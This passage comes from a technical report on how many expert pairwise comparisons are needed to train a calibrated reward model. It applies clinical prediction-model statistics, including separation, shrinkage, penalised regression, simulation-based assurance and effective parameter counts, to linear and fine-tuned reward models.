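The top row is probably too optimistic. If the true score gaps follow a bell curve, a loss of 0.55 corresponds to a c-statistic of about 0.8, where Pavlou and colleagues' correction of at least 20% would raise 309 to about 370. In the top two rows, the average-error criterion is stricter than the shrinkage criterion, and under it 500 comparisons support eight parameters and 300 support only four. All these figures are also averages, so an individual model can do worse. Pavlou and colleagues' results for 4 and 22 predictors suggest that, even with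 the right sample size, a model with ten has between an 8% and a 21% chance of a calibration slope below 0.8.

L is hard to guess in advance, and a small pilot study barely helps. Suppose a developer tests an existing reward model on 100 expert comparisons and gets an average loss of 0.60, with a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. For ten parameters, the minimum number of comparisons would be about 250 if the loss were 0.52 and about 3,400 if it were 0.68. An overconfident model can also have a loss above 0.693, which makes R² negative, and the formula then can't be used until the developer recalibrates the model.

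L also depends on which pairs the experts see. If the developer always pairs a good answer with a terrible one, the experts' choices are easy to predict, L is low, and the formula gives a small sample. Two competent answers are much harder to tell apart, so a developer who will use the model on such pairs should estimate L from similar ones.

Reward models usually use far more than ten features. If a developer leaves a language model unchanged and fits a new last layer to its 4,096 features, the formula gives about 196,000 comparisons at a loss of 0.60. Early stopping and penalties on large weights change the calculation, because the formula assumes neither is used. Without them, a few hundred comparisons are too few for the fit to work at all.

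### Separation

When some set of weights reproduces every verdict in the training data, making those weights larger always lowers the loss, so no finite set is best and the weights keep growing for as long as the software runs. Statisticians call this separation, and it can happen even with one feature. If experts prefer the answer that cites a guideline 70% of the time, there is a 3% chance that they will prefer it in all of the first ten comparisons, and the best-fitting weight is then infinite.

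With many features, separation becomes almost certain, even if the verdicts are random. *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (Cover, 1965) shows that if coin tosses decide the verdicts and there are twice as many comparisons as features, there is a 50% chance that some set of weights will match every verdict. The probability changes sharply around that point. For 300 coin-toss verdicts, the large-sample formula in a set of university notes, *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a 1% chance of separation with 130 features and a 99% chance with 170. With 300 features or more, separation is certain unless some of the comparisons duplicate each other's information. According to 37steps' *curse of dimensionality*, pattern recognition researchers long followed a rule of thumb based on this result and used at most half as many features as samples.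 That avoids separation in most cases, but it allows as few as two comparisons per feature, while the medical formula gives 48 at a loss of 0.60.

Real verdicts become separable with fewer features than coin tosses do, because the features predict some of them. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) derives the threshold for logistic regression with normally distributed features. The threshold depends on the strength of the signal, which for comparisons is the standard deviation of the true score gaps. With no signal, it is Cover's threshold of half as many features as comparisons, and it falls towards zero as the signal grows. It is the same with or without an intercept. For a standard deviation of 1, at which even a perfect model has a log loss of about 0.60, solving the paper's equation gives a threshold of about 0.44 features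 per comparison. At that strength, 300 comparisons are separable once there are more than about 130 features, and a model with 4,096 features would need more than 9,300 comparisons to have finite best-fitting weights.

Pass/fail judgments can become separable with fewer features than comparisons can. Candès and Sur calculate that if 90% of outcomes fall on one side, the threshold is 0.255 features per judgment, even when the features don't predict the outcome. If a tenth of answers fail, 300 judgments are separable with more than about 76 features.

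These thresholds describe the limit of very large datasets, but they also seem accurate for finite ones. Candès and Sur's simulations with 4,000 observations closely matched the predicted curve, and *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) reports that the transition is sharp for finite samples too. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to other models of yes-or-no outcomes and to a wider family of feature distributions.

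Even with enough comparisons to avoid separation, predictions can still be unreliable. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 observations with 800 features, or five observations per feature, and a strong signal. The fitted coefficients were about 1.5 times too large. An error of that size turns a true probability of 85% into a prediction of about 93%, before any random error. The coefficients' standard deviation across datasets was 4.75, compared with the 2.66 predicted by textbook formulas. The standard test at the 5% level also flagged useless features 10.8% of the time. A developer who reads the fitted weights to learn what specialists value would therefore find preferences that don't exist.

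### Bounds from learning theory

Computer scientists have approached sample size from another direction, by proving limits on how wrong a fitted reward model can be. For a linear score with p fixed features, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a bound of the form

error ≤ C × √((p + ln(1/δ)) / n)

The error is the typical difference between the estimated and true score gaps across the training pairs, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and C is a constant. Halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the comparisons needed for the same error, which agrees with the medical formula.

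If only a few features matter, far fewer comparisons can be enough. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, study the case in which only k of the p features affect the experts' choices and the developer doesn't know which. They prove that roughly k ln(p/k) can then replace p in the bound. If ten features out of 4,096 matter, this comes to about 60, compared with 10 if the developer had known which ones mattered. Medical statisticians count all 4,096 as candidate parameters, but their formula is for models whose weights are fitted without constraint, whereas Yao and colleagues' methods force most weights to zero.

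Yao and colleagues also tested the idea on a small Llama language model with 2,048 frozen features. They added a penalty that pushes the weights of weak features to zero, and test accuracy rose by at least 3% on two public preference datasets. With 800 comparisons, the smallest sample for which they report the number of features kept, the model kept about 4.5% of its features on one dataset, or roughly 92. With 3,200 comparisons, it kept 7.5%, or about 154. The gain in accuracy is encouraging, but it isn't clear that a small fixed set of features drives people's preferences, because the number kept grew with the data and even 92 is far more than the ten in the example.

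The constants in these bounds are either unspecified or too large to give a useful sample size. Zhu and colleagues' main result gives no value for C. In Yao and colleagues' standard example, where no true score gap exceeds 1, the constant for the best possible sparse method is about 1,280. With ten useful features out of 4,096 and 500 comparisons, the bound guarantees, at 95% confidence, a mean squared error in the score gaps below about 160. A model that predicted 50% for every pair would have an error of at most 1. The guaranteed error falls below 1 only beyond about 81,000 comparisons, or more than 600,000 for the method that a computer can actually run. Worst-case bounds are usually very loose, and the experiment with 800 comparisons shows that far smaller samples can be useful. The bounds are a good guide to how the required sample grows, but a developer can't use them to decide between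 300 comparisons and 3,000.

They are not much help with calibration either. A limit on the error in score gaps also limits the error in probabilities, but it doesn't show whether a model's gaps are too large or too small. The error is also measured only on the pairs that the experts judged. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) estimates the weights only up to an unknown multiple, which is enough to rank answers but provides no probabilities. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) treats calibration separately and derives the calibration error of regularised logistic regression for a fixed ratio of features to observations, though for a specific model of the data.

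Results with real language models suggest that a reward model can be far more confident than its ranking accuracy justifies. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) fitted linear scores to the frozen features of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets. That is about two and a half comparisons per feature, close to the point of separation. On a common test set labelled by another reward model, the four models ranked between 74% and 82% of pairs correctly, with average score gaps between 8.8 and 11.3. If those are raw scores, the Bradley–Terry model turns a gap of 8.8 into a probability above 99.9%, so the models were nearly certain about a typical pair despite ranking 18% to 26% of pairs wrongly. Pukdee and colleagues treat large gaps as helpful because small errors are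 then less likely to reverse a ranking, but gaps of this size would be a serious fault for a monitor that relies on the probabilities.

### Assumptions that could fail

All the sample sizes above depend on the assumption that the score is linear in fixed features. Theorists still rely on this assumption, which *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) calls "widely used". It holds exactly if the developer fits only the last layer. If the developer also fine-tunes earlier layers, the features change during training, so p no longer has an obvious value.

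The formula also treats every comparison as independent, but two pairs that share an answer are correlated. In a rare field, developers may try to stretch a few answers by comparing each of them with all the others. Twenty-five answers yield 300 pairs, but the feature differences in those pairs are all combinations of the same 24 differences. The data can therefore determine at most 24 weights, however many features there are and however many verdicts experts give on those answers. Kadıoğlu and colleagues prove a guarantee that allows for the correlation, and it requires the number of distinct answers to grow in proportion to the number of features.

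Even so, comparisons among a small set of items can sometimes train a large model to rank well. Kadıoğlu and colleagues cite a study in which Yıldız and others trained a neural network with 5.9 million parameters on comparisons among just 80 images and reached a c-statistic of 0.92 on test data. This is a reason not to treat the table as a limit on what a reward model can rank. It doesn't show that the network's probabilities were right, because the c-statistic measures only ranking.

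A reward model also needs a link function, the curve that turns score gaps into probabilities. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve, while the older Thurstone model uses the normal distribution. Sun and colleagues show that the choice is an assumption about how annotators' personal biases vary, and they say the logistic curve is popular because it fits better and is mathematically convenient. When the two curves have the same slope at zero, they nearly agree for moderate gaps. For a gap of 1, both give about 73%. For a gap of 4, the logistic curve gives a 1.8% chance that the expert prefers the lower-scoring answer, and the normal curve gives 0.6%. A few hundred comparisons will include too few of these cases to show which curve is right. The choice hardly affects ranking, but it matters for a monitor that passes only answers with a 99% chance of being acceptable.

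An expert might prefer A to B because it is safer, B to C because it is more complete, and C to A because it is clearer. As Fang and colleagues point out, no set of scores can reproduce a cycle like this. More data doesn't fix this. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model and preferences that don't, and measured the average error in the predicted probabilities. With 128 comparisons, the error was 6.9 percentage points for preferences that fit and 10.2 for those that don't. With 131,072 comparisons, the errors fell to 2.8 and 6.6 points.

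To save experts' time, a developer can ask them to correct a flawed answer instead of comparing two independent ones, and record the corrected version as the winner. This may create this kind of mismatch. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model suits data in which the winning and losing answers to a question arise independently, and they cite editing a losing answer into a winning one as a strong violation of that condition. Such pairs may still teach a model which corrections experts make, but a developer shouldn't count them as ordinary comparisons when calculating sample size.

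## Can shrinkage make up for too few judgments?

The sample-size formula assumes that the developer fits every weight freely. With a small dataset, statisticians often use shrinkage instead, which pulls the fitted weights towards zero. On average this helps, because overfitting makes predictions too extreme and shrinkage makes them less extreme. But a developer who collects 150 comparisons instead of 500 has to use those 150 to estimate how much to shrink the weights, and that estimate is often badly wrong.

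### Uniform shrinkage

The simplest method is to fit the model as usual and then multiply every weight by the same factor, S, which also multiplies every score gap by S. Suppose a reward model gives answer A a 90% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. With S = 0.9, the gap becomes 1.98 and the probability falls to 1/(1 + exp(−1.98)), or about 88%. With S = 0.5, it falls to 75%. Shrinkage pulls these predictions towards 50% because a model of pairwise comparisons has no intercept. A clinical risk model has one, which researchers refit after shrinkage to keep the average prediction correct, so its predictions move towards the average risk.

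An analyst can estimate S with the formula 1 − p/LR or by bootstrapping. *Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance* (Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues, 2020) describes the bootstrap steps. The analyst draws cases at random from the dataset, with replacement, to make a new dataset of the same size, and repeats the whole fitting process on it, including any selection of predictors. The analyst then applies the new model to the original data and finds the factor that would make its predictions fit best. S is the average of this factor over 200 repeats.

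### Ridge and lasso

Ridge regression builds the shrinkage into the fit. For a Bradley–Terry model, it finds the weights that minimise

Σ ln(1 + exp(−d)) + λ Σ w²

The first sum is the ordinary log loss over the comparisons, where d is the score of the answer the expert chose minus the score of the other one. The second sum, over the weights w, penalises large weights. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and when λ is zero there is no shrinkage.

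In the earlier example, an expert picked the answer that cites a guideline in nine of ten comparisons, although specialists prefer such answers only 70% of the time. The ordinary fit gives a weight of 2.20 and a predicted preference of 90%. Ridge with λ = 0.1 gives 1.84 and 86%, and λ = 1 gives 0.92 and 72%, which is close to the true 70%. If the expert had picked the citing answer all ten times, the ordinary weight would have been infinite, but with λ = 1 it would have been 1.18. Ridge therefore keeps the weights finite even under separation, but whether they are the right size depends on λ.

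The lasso penalises the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares:

Σ ln(1 + exp(−d)) + λ Σ |w|

The lasso sets some weights to exactly zero, so it also selects features. Ridge makes weights small but keeps them all. With either method, the developer should first rescale the features to have similar spreads. Otherwise the penalty depends on the units, and would be heavier for length measured in thousands of words than for length measured in words.

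Developers usually choose λ by cross-validation. They split the comparisons into, say, ten parts, which gives only 15 comparisons per part if there are 150 in total. They fit the model to nine parts with many values of λ and measure the log loss on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set once, then keep the λ with the lowest average loss.

### Bayesian priors

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for what the analyst expects the weights to be before seeing any data. *Think before you shrink* (van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues, 2023) explains that ridge finds the most probable weights under a prior shaped like a bell curve centred on zero. The lasso does the same for a Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails.

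This lets a developer judge whether a value of λ is reasonable. In the ridge formula above, λ = 1 corresponds to a prior variance of 0.5, which Sullivan and Greenland recommended in 2013 for small datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Choosing it means being 95% confident that, when two responses differ only by one unit in a single feature, the probability that the expert prefers either one is between 20% and 80%.

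Fixing the prior in advance avoids tuning. A fully Bayesian analysis instead gives λ a prior and averages over its plausible values, so the predictions reflect the uncertainty about how much to shrink. Firth's correction, a fixed penalty used to remove the small-sample bias in logistic regression, also needs no tuning. It keeps the weights finite under separation but shrinks them only a little.

### Why the estimate fails when it matters most

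The guideline example also shows the problem with estimating the amount of shrinkage from the data. The true weight in the example is 0.85. The table applies the formula 1 − p/LR to four possible results from ten comparisons.

| Times the expert picks the citing answer | Fitted weight | Factor that would correct it | Factor the formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.41 | 2.09 | −1.48 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
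| 8 | 1.39 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 2.20 | 0.39 | 0.86 |

Nine picks out of ten make the feature look highly informative, so the formula barely shrinks its weight, which is far too large. Seven picks give exactly the right weight, but the formula cuts it by 61%. Six picks give a negative shrinkage factor, which would reverse the model's ranking.

The same pattern appears in cases less extreme than ten comparisons. Riley and colleagues warned in their 2020 guide that the estimated shrinkage is usually too weak when a model fits very well by chance. Van Calster and colleagues tested this in 60 simulated scenarios, with samples from 30 to 5,000 patients and 1,000 datasets per scenario. Shrinkage brought the calibration slope closer to 1 on average. With most methods, however, the slope varied more between datasets than without shrinkage, and the estimated amount of shrinkage tended to be lowest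 in the datasets that needed the most. Firth's correction was the exception to both findings.

The scenarios most like expert comparisons are those in which half the patients have the outcome. In one of these, with five uncorrelated predictors, Van Calster and colleagues measured the typical distance between the logarithm of the slope and its ideal value of zero. With 30 patients, ridge made calibration worse, increasing this distance from 1.25 without shrinkage to 2.23. It helped slightly in larger samples, where there was less to correct, reducing the distance from 0.38 to 0.35 with 100 patients and from 0.13 to 0.12 with 500. Uniform shrinkage by bootstrapping did better than no shrinkage at every sample size, with distances of 0.94 for 30 patients and 0.28 for 100.

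They also give a real example, a model for diagnosing ovarian cancer whose developers had considered 52 parameters with data on 754 patients. In 312 other patients its slope was 1.09, so its predictions were slightly too cautious, although one would expect a model developed this way to be overfitted. Applying the formula's shrinkage factor of 0.89 would have raised the slope to 1.22. Only 75 of those 312 patients had cancer, so the slope is uncertain.

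Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, measured the uncertainty in the shrinkage factor S. They built a model of blood pressure with seven predictors, using data from 262 patients. Bootstrapping gave an S of 0.94, with a 95% range from 0.77 to 1.18. When they cut the sample to 50 patients, the estimate fell to 0.78 and the range widened, running from 0.43 to 1.21. With 50 patients, they therefore could not tell whether to cut the coefficients by more than half or enlarge them by a fifth.

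Better tuning can only partly make up for too few judgments. *To tune or not to tune* (2021) simulated an analyst who already knows every true probability and picks the best ridge penalty, λ, for each dataset. Even this analyst's choice of λ varied a great deal between small datasets, so part of the problem is that each dataset needs a different penalty.

### Simulating the study in advance

Before collecting any data, a developer can find out how often a planned method would fail. Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2025) show how to do this for any method, with or without shrinkage, in *A general sample size framework*. They calculate both average performance and assurance, which is the probability that one dataset of a given size will yield a model that meets a stated standard, such as a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1.

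Their example is a model that predicts whether a woman with pre-eclampsia will have serious complications before she leaves hospital. The framework has ten steps:

1. List the candidate predictors, along with any characteristics needed to check fairness. The example has nine predictors, which take ten parameters.
2. Specify how the predictors vary together in the target population. Earlier researchers supplied a synthetic dataset of about 1.6 million women.
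3. Write down a reference model, an equation that stands in for the truth. Here it came from earlier studies and has a c-statistic of 0.76, with complications in 68% of women.
4. Create a large target population, in this case 100,000 women, and draw each woman's outcome at random from her risk under the reference model.
5. Draw a development dataset of the planned size in the same way.
6. Build a model from it exactly as planned, including any tuning or selection of predictors.
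7. Use the model to predict the risk of everyone in the target population.
8. Measure its performance and compare it with the reference model's, overall and in any subgroups that matter for fairness.
9. Repeat steps 5 to 8, ideally at least 1,000 times, and summarise the results.
10. Try other sample sizes and other reference models.

If nobody knows whether a predictor is useful, Riley and colleagues advise leaving it out of the reference model but keeping it among the candidates, where it acts as noise.

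They compared several methods using data from 456 women, the minimum that the older formula gives for a shrinkage factor of 0.9, and from 75 women. The larger size is close to the 478 comparisons that the formula gives for a reward model with ten weights and a log loss of 0.60, so the results are a reasonable guide to how the methods might perform for such a model.

| Method | Mean slope, 75 women | 95% range, 75 women | Chance of a slope from 0.9 to 1.1, 75 women | Mean slope, 456 women | Chance of a slope from 0.9 to 1.1, 456 women |
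|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 0.45 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 1% | 0.89 | 36% |
| Uniform shrinkage (formula) | 1.17 | −5.06 to 7.58 | 11% | 0.98 | 46% |
| Ridge, cross-validated | 1.83 | 0.18 to 8.14 | 13% | 1.17 | 31% |
| Lasso, cross-validated | 0.93 | −0.03 to 3.23 | 12% | 1.03 | 47% |
| Bayesian ridge | 1.27 | 0.35 to 4.02 | 12% | 1.00 | 50% |
| Bayesian lasso | 0.53 | 0.25 to 0.94 | 3% | 0.89 | 39% |

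With 75 women and no shrinkage, the predictions are more than twice as extreme as they should be. Ridge overcorrects, making them too cautious. The lasso is almost perfect on average, but individual lasso models range from having no predictive value to being far too cautious, so the average is a poor guide to the one model a team would build. No method in the table has more than a 13% chance of meeting the standard.

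Even with 456 women, the best method has only a 50% chance of meeting the stricter standard for the slope. Bayesian ridge has a 70% chance of meeting a looser standard, a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. Riley and colleagues found that raising this chance to 90% takes about 1,000 women, more than twice the formula's minimum.

They also tried random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. With 75 women, a forest of shallow trees had a mean slope of 0.97 and a 40% chance of meeting the stricter standard, far better than any method in the table. With 456 women, its mean slope was 1.63 and it had no chance of meeting the standard. Its good calibration in the small sample was probably a coincidence, with overfitting offsetting the tendency of shallow trees to give predictions too close to the average.

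Useless predictors make the problems of a small sample much worse. When Riley and colleagues added ten of them to the 75-woman example, the mean slope fell from 0.45 to 0.17 without shrinkage and from 1.17 to 0.41 with uniform shrinkage.

Whether poor calibration matters depends on the decision. Suppose doctors transfer a woman to a specialist unit if her predicted risk is at least 50%. Net benefit weighs correct transfers against unnecessary ones. Transferring every woman would achieve 88% of the reference model's net benefit, and models built from 75 women achieved about 88% to 91%, so they were little or no better than using no model.

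The results also depend on the reference model, which is partly a guess. Riley and colleagues therefore repeated the lasso simulations with a mixture of reference models, whose c-statistics ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The calibration results barely changed, but the chance that a model built from 456 women would keep at least 90% of the achievable net benefit fell from 98% to 75%.

### Meeting the minimum is not enough

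In *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* (2021), Martin, Riley and colleagues found similar variation in eight simulated scenarios, each with ten predictors and samples of the recommended size. In one scenario, half the patients had the outcome and all ten predictors were useful. The median slope was 0.86 without shrinkage (95% range 0.69 to 1.13) and 1.03 with ridge (0.81 to 1.43). Ridge had turned a set of mostly overconfident models into a mixture of overconfident and overcautious ones.

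Martin and colleagues also used intensive-care records to predict deaths in hospital. The formula gave a minimum of 2,590 patients for 23 parameters. A random sample of that size produced a slope of 0.90 without shrinkage, with a 95% bootstrap range of 0.74 to 1.05. With all 28,859 patients, the slope was 0.99, with a range of 0.94 to 1.03. They recommend using shrinkage only on samples that meet the minimum, and reporting the bootstrap variation in both the slope and the amount of shrinkage.

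*Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (Pavlou, Omar and Ambler, 2025) gives an approximate formula for estimating assurance without simulation. The figures below are new calculations that apply this formula to a reward model with ten freely fitted weights, an expected log loss of 0.60 and a c-statistic of 0.74.

| Comparisons | Chance of a slope from 0.85 to 1.15 |
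|---|---|
| 300 | 49% |
| 478 (the minimum for S = 0.9) | 67% |
| 700 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 89% |

The recommended sample size is least reliable for models with few predictors. In Pavlou and colleagues' simulations, a sample chosen for a typical slope of 0.9 gave a 73% chance of a slope in this range with 12 predictors but only 54% with four. Raising the chance to 80% with four predictors took 2.7 times as many patients. With 18 or more predictors, a typical slope of 0.9 and an 80% chance of a slope in this range required about the same number of patients.

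### The case for shrinking anyway

These studies show that shrinkage gives little assurance about a single small dataset, but it can still reduce the average error, so they don't show that developers should avoid it. In the pre-eclampsia example with 75 women, the predicted risks were wrong by an average of 15 percentage points without shrinkage and by 11 to 14 points with the methods in the table. *Review and evaluation of penalised regression methods for risk prediction* reports a similar result from simulations based on 128 patients with penile cancer, 25 of whom had the outcome. Every shrinkage method improved calibration, and most reduced prediction error, though predictions from ridge tended to be not extreme enough.

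Shrinkage can increase even the average error, depending on the method. With 456 women, the average error was 5.1 points without shrinkage, 7.8 with cross-validated ridge and 8.0 with the cross-validated lasso. It stayed at about 5 with uniform shrinkage and Bayesian ridge. This is a reason to check the result of a standard cross-validated penalty before relying on it.

Van de Wiel and colleagues blame much of shrinkage's poor reputation on the habit of using one cross-validated penalty for every predictor. They split a blood-pressure study of 21,570 people into small samples and gave well-established predictors, such as age, a different penalty from the rest. Two penalties with 50 people gave the same accuracy as ordinary ridge regression with about 85, or no shrinkage with about 135. Even when they assigned the predictors to groups at random, two penalties did almost as well as one. The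 reduction in sample size would probably be smaller for a reward model, because a yes-or-no judgment carries much less information than a blood-pressure reading.

For yes-or-no outcomes, van de Wiel and colleagues simulated datasets of 50 people with five predictors. A Bayesian method with a separate penalty for each predictor matched Firth's correction on calibration and predicted more accurately, especially when the signal was weak. But they used only 50 training sets per setting and measured calibration against the true risks instead of observed outcomes, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Van Calster and colleagues'.

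Pavlou, Omar and Ambler studied how much shrinkage could reduce the number of patients needed. With six predictors and a sample size chosen to give a typical slope of 0.9, uniform shrinkage raised the chance of an acceptable slope only from 60% to 65%. With ten predictors, it reduced the sample needed for an 80% chance from 2,460 patients to about 2,000. A reduction of about a fifth is useful, but it can't make 150 comparisons as good as 500. Pavlou and colleagues advise choosing the sample size as if there were no shrinkage and then shrinking anyway, unless the model has very few predictors.

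### Applying this to reward models

Uniform shrinkage doesn't change a ranking if S is above zero. It therefore has no effect on best-of-N, and in reinforcement learning it only has the same effect as a slightly stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. It does help with monitoring. A negative S would reverse the ranking, which probably happened in some of the 75-woman simulations, where uniform shrinkage produced c-statistics as low as 0.33. A developer who gets a negative estimate should conclude that the data can't support the model.

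Ridge, the lasso and most Bayesian priors can change rankings because they shrink some weights more than others. This can help best-of-N if the suppressed features matched the experts' choices by luck, and hurt it if specialists care about those features. In the pre-eclampsia example with 75 women, the average c-statistic was 0.68 without shrinkage, 0.70 with Bayesian ridge and 0.62 with the cross-validated lasso. Separate penalties for different features suit reward models well, since a developer often knows that some features matter, such as a correct dose, and is guessing about others.

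How dangerous excessive shrinkage is for a monitor depends on the value its predictions shrink towards. Suppose a monitor compares each new answer with a trusted one and decides without an expert only when it gives one of them at least a 90% chance of being better. Too much shrinkage pulls its predictions towards 50%, so it sends more cases to the experts. This takes more of the experts' time but is fairly safe. If a monitor is trained on pass/fail judgments, its predictions shrink towards the average failure rate. If a tenth of answers fail and the monitor blocks those with a predicted risk above 20%, enough shrinkage will make it pass everything.

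The simulation framework should be easier to use for reward models than for medicine. Step 2 is often hard for medical researchers, who may have no data on how their predictors vary together. A developer can generate thousands of answers to realistic questions and compute their features without consulting an expert. To build the reference model, the developer still has to guess which features specialists value and how predictable their choices are, and should try several guesses. Each simulated dataset also has to copy the planned design. If the real data will compare 25 answers with one another in 300 pairs, the simulated data must too, and no answer should appear in both the training and test pairs of a cross-validation split. Otherwise the test pairs will be too similar to the training pairs, and the chosen penalty will probably be too weak.

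## What changes when the reward model is a fine-tuned language model?

The sample sizes so far apply when a developer leaves the language model unchanged and fits a few weights to its features. Most developers fine-tune instead, so training also adjusts the weights inside the language model, often billions of them. At a log loss of 0.60, the medical formula gives about 48 comparisons per weight, or about 380 billion for a model with eight billion weights. Developers get useful reward models from a tiny fraction of that, so the number of weights can't be the right value of p.

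Fine-tuning a pretrained model usually changes its weights only slightly. A weight that can barely change can contribute little to overfitting, so it makes sense to count it as a small fraction of a parameter.

### Effective degrees of freedom

For ridge regression, statisticians have a formula for these fractions. With the penalty λ Σ w², the effective number of parameters is

p_eff = Σ h / (h + 2λ)

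The sum runs over the features, and h measures how much the comparisons reveal about a feature's weight. If the features are uncorrelated,

h = Σ x² q(1 − q)

where x is the difference between the two answers on that feature, q is the probability that the expert prefers A, and the sum runs over the comparisons. This is the Fisher information, which Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, calculate for the last layer of a reward model.

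Suppose a developer has 300 comparisons and q(1 − q) averages 0.2, so h is 60 times the average squared difference. With λ = 3, three features might count as follows.

| Average squared difference | h | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.91 parameters |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.50 parameters |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.09 parameters |

Together they count as 1.5 parameters instead of 3. The reduction can be far larger in a language model, where answers may differ a lot on a few combinations of features and hardly at all on the rest. If ten of 4,096 features resemble the top row, 90 resemble the bottom row and the others vary a hundred times less than those 90, all 4,096 count as about 21 parameters.

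Stopping training early has a similar effect. In a simple linear model whose weights start at zero, t steps of gradient descent with learning rate η move each weight a fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)^t of the way to its best-fitting value. With ten steps and η = 0.01, the three features in the table count as 1.00, 0.46 and 0.06, again totaling about 1.5. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights instead of zero, but a short run with a low learning rate limits how far the weights move in much the same way.

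The effective number of parameters roughly predicts overfitting. For a fixed λ, the average log loss on new comparisons should exceed the training loss by about p_eff/n. With 21 effective parameters and 300 comparisons, the gap is 0.07, which is three-quarters of the difference between a loss of 0.60 and the loss from guessing (0.69). A developer can estimate the gap before experts judge any answers, because h depends mainly on the answers' features.

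Putting p_eff straight into the sample-size formula would be a mistake, though, because the formula estimates how much freely fitted weights will need to shrink, and ridge has already shrunk them. The effective parameter count also rises with the amount of data. With 1,000 comparisons and the same λ, the 4,096 features count as about 45 parameters instead of 21. For a fine-tuned model, the count is only an approximation because the features change during training.

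A developer can get a value of p that fits the formula by first compressing the features with principal component analysis. This method finds the combinations of features along which answers vary most, and it requires no verdicts. Keeping the top ten combinations of a frozen model's features gives ten candidate parameters, so the formula gives 478 comparisons at a loss of 0.60. It is not known whether ten combinations chosen this way include what specialists care about.

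Theory is much less helpful for more flexible models. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on frozen features can recover the true score gaps as the data grow. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, their error bound shrinks like n^(−s/(s + d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features and s reflects how smooth the true score is. With d = 4,096 and s = 4, halving the bound takes 2^1,025 times as many comparisons, a number with more than 300 digits.

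### Intrinsic dimension and low-rank fine-tuning

Another way to count is to find the fewest adjustable numbers needed to fine-tune a pretrained model well. A researcher picks d random directions in the space of all the weights, trains the model only along those directions, and raises d until the model does nearly as well as it would with full fine-tuning. The smallest d that works is called the intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* that RoBERTa, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, could reach 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance on a paraphrase-recognition test with only 200 adjustable numbers.

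This largely explains why fine-tuning works on small datasets, but it doesn't give a value for p. Researchers find the intrinsic dimension by trying many values of d on a task with thousands of labels, which a rare field lacks. Even 200 parameters would need about 9,600 comparisons at a loss of 0.60. A developer could get a valid parameter count by fixing d at ten in advance, but ten random directions would probably predict the verdicts badly.

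Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, restricts the changes in a more practical way. A typical weight matrix in a language model is 4,096 × 4,096, which is 16.8 million weights. LoRA keeps these weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 × r and the other r × 4,096. With r = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than in the full matrix. But adapting two matrices in each of 32 layers still means adjusting about four million numbers, so this count is not useful as p either.

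The number of adjustable weights does not reliably predict which method works best. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) used 54,600 training pairs and found that a variant of LoRA clearly beat full fine-tuning at judging mathematics and code, but the best models for chat and safety used ordinary fine-tuning. With 1,000 pairs, low-rank tuning of a larger model did worse than full fine-tuning in the experiments described below.

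### The 2,000-comparison threshold

No formula gives p for a fine-tuned model, so the remaining option is to train reward models on different amounts of data and compare the results. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this on a large scale in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human verdicts would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as a stand-in for the human. It scored two answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher score always counted as the better one. They produced 100,000 comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and used varying amounts of the rest to train smaller reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and the same design as the language model GPT-3.

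In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that point they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. But the larger models did not need much less data to reach that point. Gao and colleagues say this last result contradicts some of their internal findings and may be an artefact of the setup.

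They also considered whether the small datasets had given the models too few training steps. Going through the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the quality of the answers that the reward model selected. Training for the same number of steps on four times as much fresh data made the answers substantially better, so the models had lacked information rather than training steps.

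The threshold describes models with the pretraining of 2020, and there are good reasons to think it no longer holds. If it does, the result is discouraging for someone with 300 expert comparisons, especially since a real expert's verdicts would be noisier than those of the stand-in, which never contradicted itself.

### Results with stronger pretrained models

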